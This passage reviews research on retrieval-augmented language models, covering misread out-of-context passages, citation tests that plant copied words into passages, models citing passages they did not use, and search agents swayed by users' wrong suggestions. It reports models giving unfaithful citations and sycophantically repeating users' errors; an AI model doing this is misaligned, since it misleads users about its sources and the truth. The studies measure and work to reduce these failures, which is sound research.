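All six models accepted more false claims when they had evidence, and the full study did not reliably help. GPT-5 and Sonnet accepted slightly fewer claims with the full study than with selected passages, while Qwen and Opus accepted more. If missing text were the main problem, models should accept clearly fewer false claims with the full study. But the selected passages already included those that undermined the claims, where annotators had found them, so this comparison can't show how much worse a model does when a system leaves them out.

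The low rates in the first column are probably due in part to memory, because the HealthFeedback articles were on the web and the models may have learned from them. Ghafoor and colleagues also tried ten claims from 2025 and 2026, and the models still rejected most of them, but ten is too few to settle the question. Each claim in the main test counts for 1.2 percentage points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between models mean little. There were also no true claims, so a model that tended to reject everything would have scored very well.

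With the full study, the detailed prompt raised GPT-5's rejection rate from 32.5% to 74.6%. Most of the increase came from cases where it had previously answered that there was not enough information, which is a reasonable response to a study that doesn't establish the claim. The detailed prompt lowered GPT-5's acceptance rate only from 20.6% to 15.9%, and it raised Opus's from 32.1% to 38.6%.

### An apt passage beside a misleading one

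A system that searches a large collection often retrieves good and bad evidence together. To test which a model relies on, researchers would need to give it both a suitable passage and one that supports a different answer only when read without its document. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this.

The closest experiment is *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), whose 959 multiple-choice questions each ask for a fact about a particular time, place or entity, such as California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. For that question, an apt passage gives the right figure. An out-of-scope passage gives the correct figure for another date, such as 1 January 2016, and a false passage gives that same figure for 2015. The out-of-scope and false passages therefore support the same wrong answer.

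Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and looked at the questions each model had answered correctly without a passage. The percentages below show how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

| Misleading passage | Shown alone | Shown with the apt passage |
|---|---|---|
| True but out of scope | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

The apt passage almost eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope one. This is encouraging, but the out-of-scope passage stated its date, so a careful reader would never have taken it as support. If the date had been in a heading that the system cut off, the passage would have seemed to answer the question about 2015, much as the false passage does, though without naming the year. It is unknown how often it would then mislead a model that also had the apt passage, but the rate probably lies between the two in the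 last column. The order of the passages might also matter, since models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came before the apt one and 3.9% when it came after.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models that recognise a mismatch act on it. In separate requests about 200 of the questions, they asked the models whether the out-of-scope passage applied to the question. The models correctly said no only 62.4% of the time, even though the mismatch was visible. On the questions where they said no, the models still gave the wrong answer 20.3% of the time after reading the passage alone. OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of this error rate, with 62.3% wrong compared with 7–19% for the other models.

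When the models saw only an out-of-scope passage, an instruction to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain roughly halved the rate of wrong answers drawn from it, to 15.1%. The models abstained on 77.9% of these questions, but the same instruction lowered their accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when they saw only the applicable passage. Wang and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of the models that had one. They tested no large commercial systems, though they used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the questions for errors.

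### Giving passages their context back

Engineers restore context to passages mostly to make them easier to find. Contextual Retrieval, which Anthropic published in 2024, has a language model write a header of the kind described earlier, 50 to 100 tokens long, for each passage. Late chunking does not change the wording. The embedding model reads the full document first, and the program then combines the results for the tokens in each passage, as described in *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026). A passage's embedding can therefore reflect text before and after it.

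The measured gains vary widely. Anthropic reported that, with its method, 35–49% fewer searches failed to return the needed passage in the top 20 results. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) notes that these figures come from an internal benchmark without peer review, and that an independent evaluation found only marginal gains. It also cites a test on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, in which late chunking lowered a standard ranking score by 21 points.

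*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) compared ordinary embeddings with ones that take the surrounding document into account. Including this context improved results for searches across a collection by an average of 4.2% for single sentences and 0.1% for paragraphs. It worsened results for finding the right passage within one document by 5.4% for sentences and 10.8% for paragraphs. This is probably because shared context makes passages from the same document look more alike, which helps to find the right document but makes its passages harder to tell apart.

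*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) introduced InSeNT, a training method that makes passages from the same document compete with one another, and ConTEB, a benchmark of searches that require context from elsewhere in the document. Leading embedding models struggled on ConTEB, and combining InSeNT with late chunking improved the results significantly. Few other benchmarks of this kind exist. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which concerns legal texts, notes that most reuse questions from older datasets, sometimes with a language model labelling which passage contains the answer. Those questions weren't necessarily written to require context, so a high score may not show that a system uses it.

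Rewriting passages to stand alone goes further, because it changes the text that the answering model reads. Choi and colleagues reported early evidence that collections of rewritten sentences are more efficient to search. But *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* found that splitting documents into single propositions performed poorly with ordinary embeddings, because the propositions lost their document context. Rewriting also loses the exact quotation that GopherCite guaranteed, so a reader who wants to check the source must trust that the rewriter understood it.

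Only some of these repairs can prevent a misreading. A better embedding helps the system find a passage, but the model still receives the same words. Added text can prevent a misreading only if it contains the right information and the system passes it to the model. "From a review of fertiliser trials" would make the sentence about Norvane easier to find, but it leaves out the fact that the review rejects the manufacturer's claim, and it might even make the sentence more convincing.

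### Why better ranking does not stop misreading

The first MissciPlus task measures how well a system finds the passage that seems to support a false claim, so a better ranker will put the misleading passage nearer the top. Ranking can still help if it also brings up the text that corrects the impression, but a ranker that rewards similarity to the claim won't necessarily favor that text.

Contracts are a good example, because an exception may be many pages from the rule it modifies. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested models on questions about credit-card agreements. Giving them eight retrieved excerpts of 900 tokens each, instead of the full agreement, slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers inspected the errors and found that the excerpts often left out conditions, exceptions or related sections.

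Other cuts only remove evidence, as with Hou and Chen's table. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the retrieved passage says that a travel company's platform attracted more customers, but leaves out the previous sentence, which says that it was an online booking platform. Better retrieval can fix these errors.

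*VELD-QA* (2026), a test of questions about long documents with charts and other visual content, distinguishes missing evidence from misread evidence by comparing answers from the correct pages alone with answers from retrieved pages. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 35–39 points lower with retrieved pages when a needed page was missing, but only 1.9–4.2 points lower when all were present. Better ranking would therefore recover most of the loss for these models. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 even when every needed page was retrieved. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page and took the wrong value from it.

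Models can also misread documents that have no text missing. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), which tested RAG systems on political claims and misleading documents, describes a system that used a document about an unrelated cost of 300 million dollars to support a figure of 300 billion. Models also mistook rhetorical language for factual support. In one of the paper's examples, a document criticised unemployment but also mentioned that official reports showed jobs being added. GPT-4o and Mistral worked through the contradiction and classified the claim correctly, but some other models given the same document did not.

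## Experiments on citations chosen after the answer

In post-rationalisation, the passage a model cites may have had no influence on its answer. When a model misreads a passage, the passage does influence the answer, as when GPT-4 accepted more false health claims after reading the misrepresented studies. Most of the evidence on post-rationalisation comes from two studies that used the planting test, which copies words from an answer into a passage that the model did not cite for those words.

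### Four words in a cartoon plot

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) give a clear example in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages and asked, "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" The model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon, and it mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still there.

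The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from numbered passages and cites them.
2. A program copies a few words from a cited statement and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the question again, and the program checks whether the same statement now cites the altered passage.

The original source still supports the answer just as well, so a model that cites the passage it relied on has no obvious reason to switch. If a model does switch, it probably chose the new source because of the copied words.

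### The first results, from Command R+

Wallat and colleagues introduced the test in December 2024, using the setup described earlier, in which Command R+ answers from five short Wikipedia passages. They took 1,444 real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Cohere's standard prompt has the model predict which passages are relevant, predict which it will cite, write an answer without citations, and then write one with citations. Much of the answer is therefore settled before the first citation appears, although the model has access to the passages throughout.

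Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) add in the published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, that in 522 of about 1,430 answers, Command R+ cited fewer passages than it had just predicted it would. They see this as a reason to question its citations, but it is weak evidence, since a model could reasonably need fewer passages than it predicted.

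The statements they copied were usually about four tokens long, often just a name. They added each to a random passage from another question, a passage the model had judged relevant but not cited, or a passage it had cited for something else. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Passage that received the words | Runs | Old statement reappeared | Altered passage cited for it | Share of runs where it reappeared | Share of all runs |
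|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The published rates of 12%, 57% and 55% count only the runs in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues discarded the others because they could not compare citations for different statements. This is reasonable, but counting all attempts would lower the 57% to 39% if the citation moved in none of the discarded runs.

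Khan and Bhuyan argue against discarding runs in this way. In their experiment, the copied words came back in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, because the model had originally written them. The return of these words therefore doesn't show that planting had an effect. The filter could also inflate the rate if the planted words made the model more likely both to repeat the statement and to cite the altered passage.

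In one example, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a random passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command R+ still cited its two original sources for the actor's name, but it added the Nixon passage as a third. The test did not require the model to drop a citation in order to add one.

It isn't clear why relevant passages received so many more citations than random ones. Their subject may be one reason, because an actor's name looks more like evidence at the end of a passage about his film than at the end of one about Nixon. Position may be another, because the researchers usually added a random passage after the original five, while an altered relevant passage replaced its original. Command R+ cited the first passage more than twice as often as the fifth, though the first was also likely to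 be the most relevant.

The planted words might also have turned some passages into real evidence. To check this, Wallat and colleagues reran the cases in which the model had cited an altered passage, giving it only that passage. The model made the same statement again in 14–21% of cases, depending on the type of passage. For relevant but uncited passages, it did so in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 of 273 when it had all the passages it had originally cited. The researchers conclude that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim.

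Both numbers surprised the researchers, who had expected almost no recoveries from the altered passages and more from the original sources. The model may have answered from memory or treated the planted name as a hint. The follow-up did not test the same questions without any passages, which would have shown how often the model could answer from memory alone.

### What happens when nobody plants anything

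Wallat and colleagues measured how often the model cited an altered passage, but not how often it would have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added this comparison, which they call a no-planting control. They subtract one rate from the other:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

They also changed the format so that each sentence had to end with exactly one citation, and the program discarded any answer that broke this rule. The words to copy were the four consecutive words with the most characters in the sentence. After the second run, the program found the new sentence that shared the most words with the old one and checked its citation. It counted every case in which it had planted words, whether or not they reappeared.

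For a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the model produces its original answer again. The sentence in that answer did not cite the passage, because the program required this when selecting it.

The control rate for a random passage had to come from new runs, because swapping in a passage from another question could itself change the citations. It rarely did so, as models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases when it contained no planted words.

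The control matters most for passages that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer. Suppose the first sentence of an answer cites passage 2 and the second cites passage 3, and the program copies words from the first sentence into passage 3. If the program then counts any citation of passage 3, it will usually find one, because the second sentence still relies on that passage. On Natural Questions, Qwen cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 such cases (84%). Without the planted words, it cited the passage in all 69, because the program had selected only passages that the answer already cited. Across the four datasets, the raw rates were 79–90% and the control rate was always 100%. The raw rates therefore don't measure post-rationalisation, since planting the words made the model less likely to cite these passages.

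When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the control rate fell to almost zero and an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points appeared. Only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues describe their 55% as the rate at which the model cited the altered passage for the same statement, so it shouldn't include citations attached to other statements. But they had no control to show how many of those citations would have appeared without the planted words.

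For relevant passages, the control compares an altered input with an unaltered one, so it can't separate the effect of these particular words from the effect of adding any words. Adding four irrelevant words to the same passage would separate the two effects. The low rate for random passages without planted words suggests that a disturbance alone rarely attracts a citation, but those passages were off topic. The program also always put the words at the end of the passage, where they may have been especially noticeable.

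### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan used the test to find out whether training search agents to answer correctly also improves their citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other groups had trained from the same model. All three were trained by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards final answers that match a reference answer. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search.

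The models answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID rely on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages. The table shows the percentage of tested sentences whose citation moved to a relevant passage that the sentence had not previously cited.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
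| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The original model's rates were clearly above zero on all four datasets. On Natural Questions, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 17.8%. Rates on RAGTruth were much lower for every model. Its answers are longer and its passages come from different sources, but the experiment can't show whether either difference caused the lower rates.

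None of the agents improved significantly on the original model. The only statistically significant difference in the twelve comparisons was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 points worse. R-Search's rate was higher on all four datasets, but no difference was significant when the researchers used random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

This isn't surprising, because the reward depends on the answer, so an agent can cite the wrong passage and still earn the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty based on the planting test, but they did not train a model with one.

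The study could have missed a modest improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, which is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the confidence interval runs from an improvement of 6.9 points to a worsening of 4.2 points. On RAGTruth, an improvement of 7 points was impossible because the original rate was 2.9%.

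The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search over several rounds but here received five passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. If it skipped the questions whose answers were hardest to cite properly, its rate would look better than it should. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

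### Why 57% and 14% are not a trend

The two studies do not show that citations became more faithful between 2024 and 2026, because they used different models and methods. Command R+ has 104 billion parameters, and Qwen has about 7 billion. Wallat and colleagues copied the phrases that Command R+ had marked as cited, while Khan and Bhuyan chose four words by their length. Wallat and colleagues also discarded runs in which the statement did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan kept them.

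The citation format may matter even more. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it only had to add the altered passage as another source. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so the test counted a move only if Qwen dropped its original source. A model could therefore have a much higher rate in the first study than in the second without being any less careful.

### What a moved citation shows

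Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. That figure is closer to the rates on two of those datasets than to the rate on QAMPARI, which was about one in eleven. The researchers measured these rates after altering a passage. In the Heath Ledger example, the original citation pointed to an article that supported the answer, and the model may well have used it. The experiment showed that the citation was easy to move, but not that it was wrong or unfaithful beforehand.

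A moved citation doesn't prove that the model answered without using the passages either. A model could learn from passage 1 that Ledger played the Joker, write its sentence and then cite whichever passage has the most similar wording. Its citation would move to the planted words even though its answer came from the retrieved text. Another model could remember the answer from training, ignore the passages while writing and then look for one that states the fact. Its citation would stay on passage 1, although this is post-rationalisation in the strict sense. The test would flag only the first model, so the rate it measures could be higher or lower than the true rate of post-rationalisation.

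The planted words also change what the passage contains. "Heath Ledger plays the" is an incomplete sentence, but it comes at the end of a passage about the Joker, so a reader could easily fill in the missing word. The prompt told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, so citing one that now contained part of the answer could count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading and say that checking a sample of the moved citations by hand, which they have not done, would show how often it applies.

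Even on that reading, the model made a poor choice, because the article about Ledger supported the whole claim and the cartoon summary contained only a fragment of it. The planting test is good evidence that matching words can outweigh better support when a model picks a citation. Wallat and colleagues also conclude that the model had answered from memory, but showing that needs a different experiment. They note that they assumed the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer, which they could not verify.

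### Changing the fact instead of the citation

Changing the relevant fact in the passages is a more direct way to find out where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

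The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly on ASQA, a dataset of factual questions. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. Among the Qwen models, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. For the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. These citations pointed to text that no longer supported the answer, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage.

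The rates depend heavily on how the researchers changed the facts. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when they moved a date by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage and decided it was wrong, rather than ignored it. An early version of the experiment left the original number in some passage titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics", so models could read the right answer from the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

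In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the changed number from the passage and the number from memory, and added that the source seemed wrong. This behaviour is arguably what a user would want, and it doesn't fit well into a simple division between answering from memory and answering from the passage.

The same test suggests that knowing an answer often doesn't stop a model from using the passages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the classified claims, but it still followed the altered passages in 191 of them. Khan and Bhuyan used the same model as their baseline, so some of the citations that moved in their study probably belonged to answers that came from the retrieved text. The datasets and prompts differ, so the two rates can't show how many.

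This method is also limited because it shows which source a model follows only when its memory and the passages disagree, and in ordinary use they usually agree. A model might rely on its memory when the passages confirm it and on the passages only when the two conflict.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment classifier could identify the citations attached to answers from memory, and it did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes a check for support. This explanation works for unaltered passages but doesn't account for their result. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that still contained the number in the answer, so the classifier should have flagged the mismatch. Its failure shows that it was poor at detecting a changed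 number.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to study the model's internal computations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question and one short document, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. For example, the question might ask for the capital of Uganda and the document might state that it is Kampala. They ran each question again with an irrelevant document, then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other, to see which values changed the model's tendency to cite.

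The question was the same in both runs, but copying the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" from one to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The values at the point where the model answered had less influence than the researchers expected. They conclude that the model relies heavily on whether the document and the question mention the same thing, and that this matching may happen alongside answering instead of depending on it.

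This fits the word-matching explanation of the planting results, but the experiment made matching an unusually good strategy. The irrelevant documents were sentences of the same form about something else, so a shared name was a reliable sign of relevance. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without giving its capital. The patching also used only one document at a time, so it tested whether the model cites a document, not how it chooses among several. In a follow-up using 6,808 questions with several documents each, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so their evidence doesn't show how separate answering is from citing.

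### Newer models and fixed passages

Nobody appears to have published a planting test on a frontier model from 2026. Command R+ dates from 2024, as does Qwen2.5, the model behind Khan and Bhuyan's agents. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Khan and Bhuyan ran all their experiments on free computing time from Kaggle, a data-science website. The test also doesn't require access to a model's internal values, so anyone who can supply the passages and read the citations can run it.

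However, if a commercial model can give different answers to the same input, the control rate for an uncited passage is no longer zero by design, and researchers would have to measure it over repeated runs. Results from smaller models also don't allow a confident prediction of how a stronger model would behave. Abbas and colleagues found that larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, but the largest was also much better at detecting that a passage had changed. A stronger model might ignore a stray fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the", or mention that the passage looks odd.

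Both planting studies also fixed the passages before the model answered. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searches because each agent would otherwise have found different evidence, and they could not have compared citations alone. Their results therefore show which of five supplied passages a model cites, but not whether an agent looks for evidence that supports its answer. An agent that settles on an answer early can write queries that favour it and stop searching when it finds support. Its citation could then pass the planting test because the cited passage states the claim.

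## Experiments on search agents that start from a wrong answer

WebGPT's question-stance test scored only finished answers, so it couldn't show where a search had gone wrong. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) suggested a wrong answer to each agent and recorded which documents it retrieved and opened before it replied.

### Where the correction gets lost

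Xiao and Yu, who work at Amazon Web Services, used a program to generate 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents. A model can't answer these questions from memory, and the program labels each document with the answer it supports. They tested ten models in several experiments. The experiment on wrong suggestions used 200 of the worlds.

One question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, the correct answer, and three later records name Maren Corvane. In one version, the user only asks the question. In another, the user adds that they believe the answer is Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The agent has a keyword search that returns up to three titles with short snippets, and a tool that opens full documents. It can make eight tool calls before it has to answer.

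Counter-evidence here means any document that names Vantiel. An agent may never retrieve one, retrieve one without opening it, or open one and still answer wrongly. For the six models that lost accuracy, the table compares runs without the wrong suggestion (left of each arrow) and with it (right). The last column covers only runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the suggested wrong answer after opening it |
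|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |

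Luna, the faster version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Sol, the more capable one, failed mainly at retrieving counter-evidence. Sol never gave the wrong answer in the 66 runs where it opened counter-evidence despite the suggestion. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved counter-evidence but didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it about as often as they did without the suggestion, but then answered wrongly more often. MiniMax also answered wrongly more often after opening counter-evidence, but it opened it somewhat less often with the suggestion and had trouble weighing the documents even without one.

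Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the results were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 5 points in either direction. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5, the tenth model, because it returned many empty responses, about twice as often without the suggestion as with it.

The agents did not have to cite anything, and a typical document was only about 18 words long, so there was almost no context to lose. The experiment therefore tests one-sided selection separately from decontextualised sources and post-rationalisation. Long web pages might produce different failures, since an agent that opens one still has to find the relevant paragraph.

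### Queries that repeat the suggestion

The wrong candidate's name appeared in 14% of Luna's queries without a suggestion and 79% with one. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%. The search tool ranks documents by matching words, so when a query includes "Maren Corvane", it ranks documents that name her higher. Each world has three such documents and the results page has three places, so one such query could fill the page with support for the wrong answer.

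Searching for the suggested name is a sensible way to start checking it, and Opus 5 also did so more often after a suggestion (29% of queries, up from 16%) with no loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from the mechanical effect of repeating the name.

A search engine that compares meanings may have a similar weakness. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) used 2,728 queries that each contained a user's misconception and measured how high different systems ranked passages that could correct it. An ordinary embedding retriever and a standard reranker both found these passages less often than CoRM-RAG, a reranker designed to handle such queries.

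But a wrong starting answer doesn't always narrow the search. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 real documents. They had each model answer from memory, then put one of its wrong answers into the conversation as an uncertain guess and let the model search with an embedding retriever. On 100 questions, the share of replies giving that wrong answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia.

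Neither model became worse at finding the page with the right answer when it started from a wrong guess. Qwen3.5 retrieved about half of these pages with or without the wrong guess, and Nemotron's share rose from 25% to 31% with it. The pages Qwen3.5 retrieved after a wrong guess differed from those of an ordinary run about as much as two ordinary runs differed. The collapse in retrieval that Xiao and Yu saw may therefore depend on their tiny collections and keyword search, or on the GPT-5.6 models, which Pagadala and colleagues did not test.

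Agents in both studies often left good results unopened. In a smaller experiment on 25 or 26 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the right answer at the top of the first results. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs, with no consistent difference between runs with and without the wrong guess. When they put the decisive passage in the prompt, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with an irrelevant passage. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

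### Deference to the user

The wrong answer in Xiao and Yu's experiment came from the user, so an agent that repeated it may have been deferring to the user rather than defending a hypothesis of its own. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points. Luna gained the most from correct suggestions and lost the most from wrong ones. If users are usually right, following them will often help. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines tests of sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user at the expense of the truth. It argues that a shift towards the user's opinion means little unless the tester also knows whether that opinion and the model's first answer were correct.

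The even split of documents also makes it possible for the agent to defer to the user. Three documents support each side, so the agent can't decide by counting them and has to notice that records from the time deserve more trust than later ones. A model that treats the user's belief as a seventh piece of evidence could read everything and still choose the wrong author.

In another version, Xiao and Yu had agents state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and the only detectable change was an improvement for GLM-5. This result doesn't show that only the user's opinion matters, because an agent has no way to guess the name of a fictional author, so its hypothesis was unlikely to match the wrong candidate.

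Pagadala and colleagues make a better comparison by presenting the same kind of wrong answer either as the user's guess or as the assistant's own earlier reply. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron together repeated it in 20.3% of runs when it came from the user and 14.7% when it came from the assistant. Some of that gap may come from differences in phrasing, since a smaller comparison with identical wording found an average difference of zero (95% confidence interval ±6 points). Deference to the user can't be the whole explanation if models also repeat errors presented as their own earlier replies.

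Stronger pressure from the user reduced accuracy more. In a test without search, the researchers gave four models passages containing the right answer. When a user claimed to be certain of a wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron, 12.6 for gpt-oss and at most 3.5 for Qwen3.5 and Gemma. gpt-oss lost more correct answers by declining to answer than by agreeing with the user. A confident wrong statement from the assistant lowered accuracy by 16.1 points for Nemotron and at most 2.0 for the other models.

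An agent's earlier searches can also keep it searching in the wrong direction. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of either ten search steps that led to a dead end or ten neutral steps of the same length. Eight of nine models were less likely to change direction after the dead-end history. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven. In a separate comparison, describing the earlier work as another assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference.

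### Testing a guess without documents

A model that tests its own guess isn't deferring to anyone. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a game that the psychologist Peter Wason used in 1960 to study how people test their ideas. Wason told players that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. Players could propose other triples and learn whether each one followed it. The rule was that the numbers increased. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear yes and keep the guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, but it would show that the guess is too narrow.

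Each model played 80 games with a variety of rules, alternating between stating a guess and testing a triple for up to 45 turns. The researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. There were eleven settings, because some models were run with reasoning both on and off. The ratio was between 0.14 and 0.72 in all of them, so every model mostly tested examples that fitted its guess. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

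A test that fits the guess can still come back negative and refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this but note that their hidden rules were generally broad. Success also depends on more than the ratio. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The researchers then tried giving the model two instructions that help people. The first was to pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. The second was to look for two complementary rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. They report that such instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%, but their detailed results show that these averages cover only the six settings with reasoning turned on. In the other five settings, the average rose from 19% to 25%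 with the first instruction and fell to 13% with the second.

Training can teach a model some of this behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the first instruction, then gave it competition mathematics problems. After a wrong answer, it could try again up to five times. It eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the original model. A 32-billion-parameter version showed no significant gain.

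The number game isolates how models look for evidence better than a web search does, but it is also easier, because every query gets a true answer. A search agent that looks for evidence against its guess gets documents, some of them wrong, and has to decide how much to trust them.

### Telling agents to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu tried two short instructions on six models that had received the wrong suggestion. The first was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with runs that had the same suggestion but no added instruction.

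| Model | Seek opposing evidence: opening | Seek opposing evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opening | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

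Seeking opposing evidence reversed nearly all of the loss caused by the wrong suggestion for Sol, and about two thirds of it for Luna and Qwen3-Next. The instruction to read both sides helped the GPT-5.6 models less, probably because it applies only to candidates the agent has already seen. An agent whose first search returns only documents about Maren Corvane can follow it without ever coming across Dagny Vantiel.

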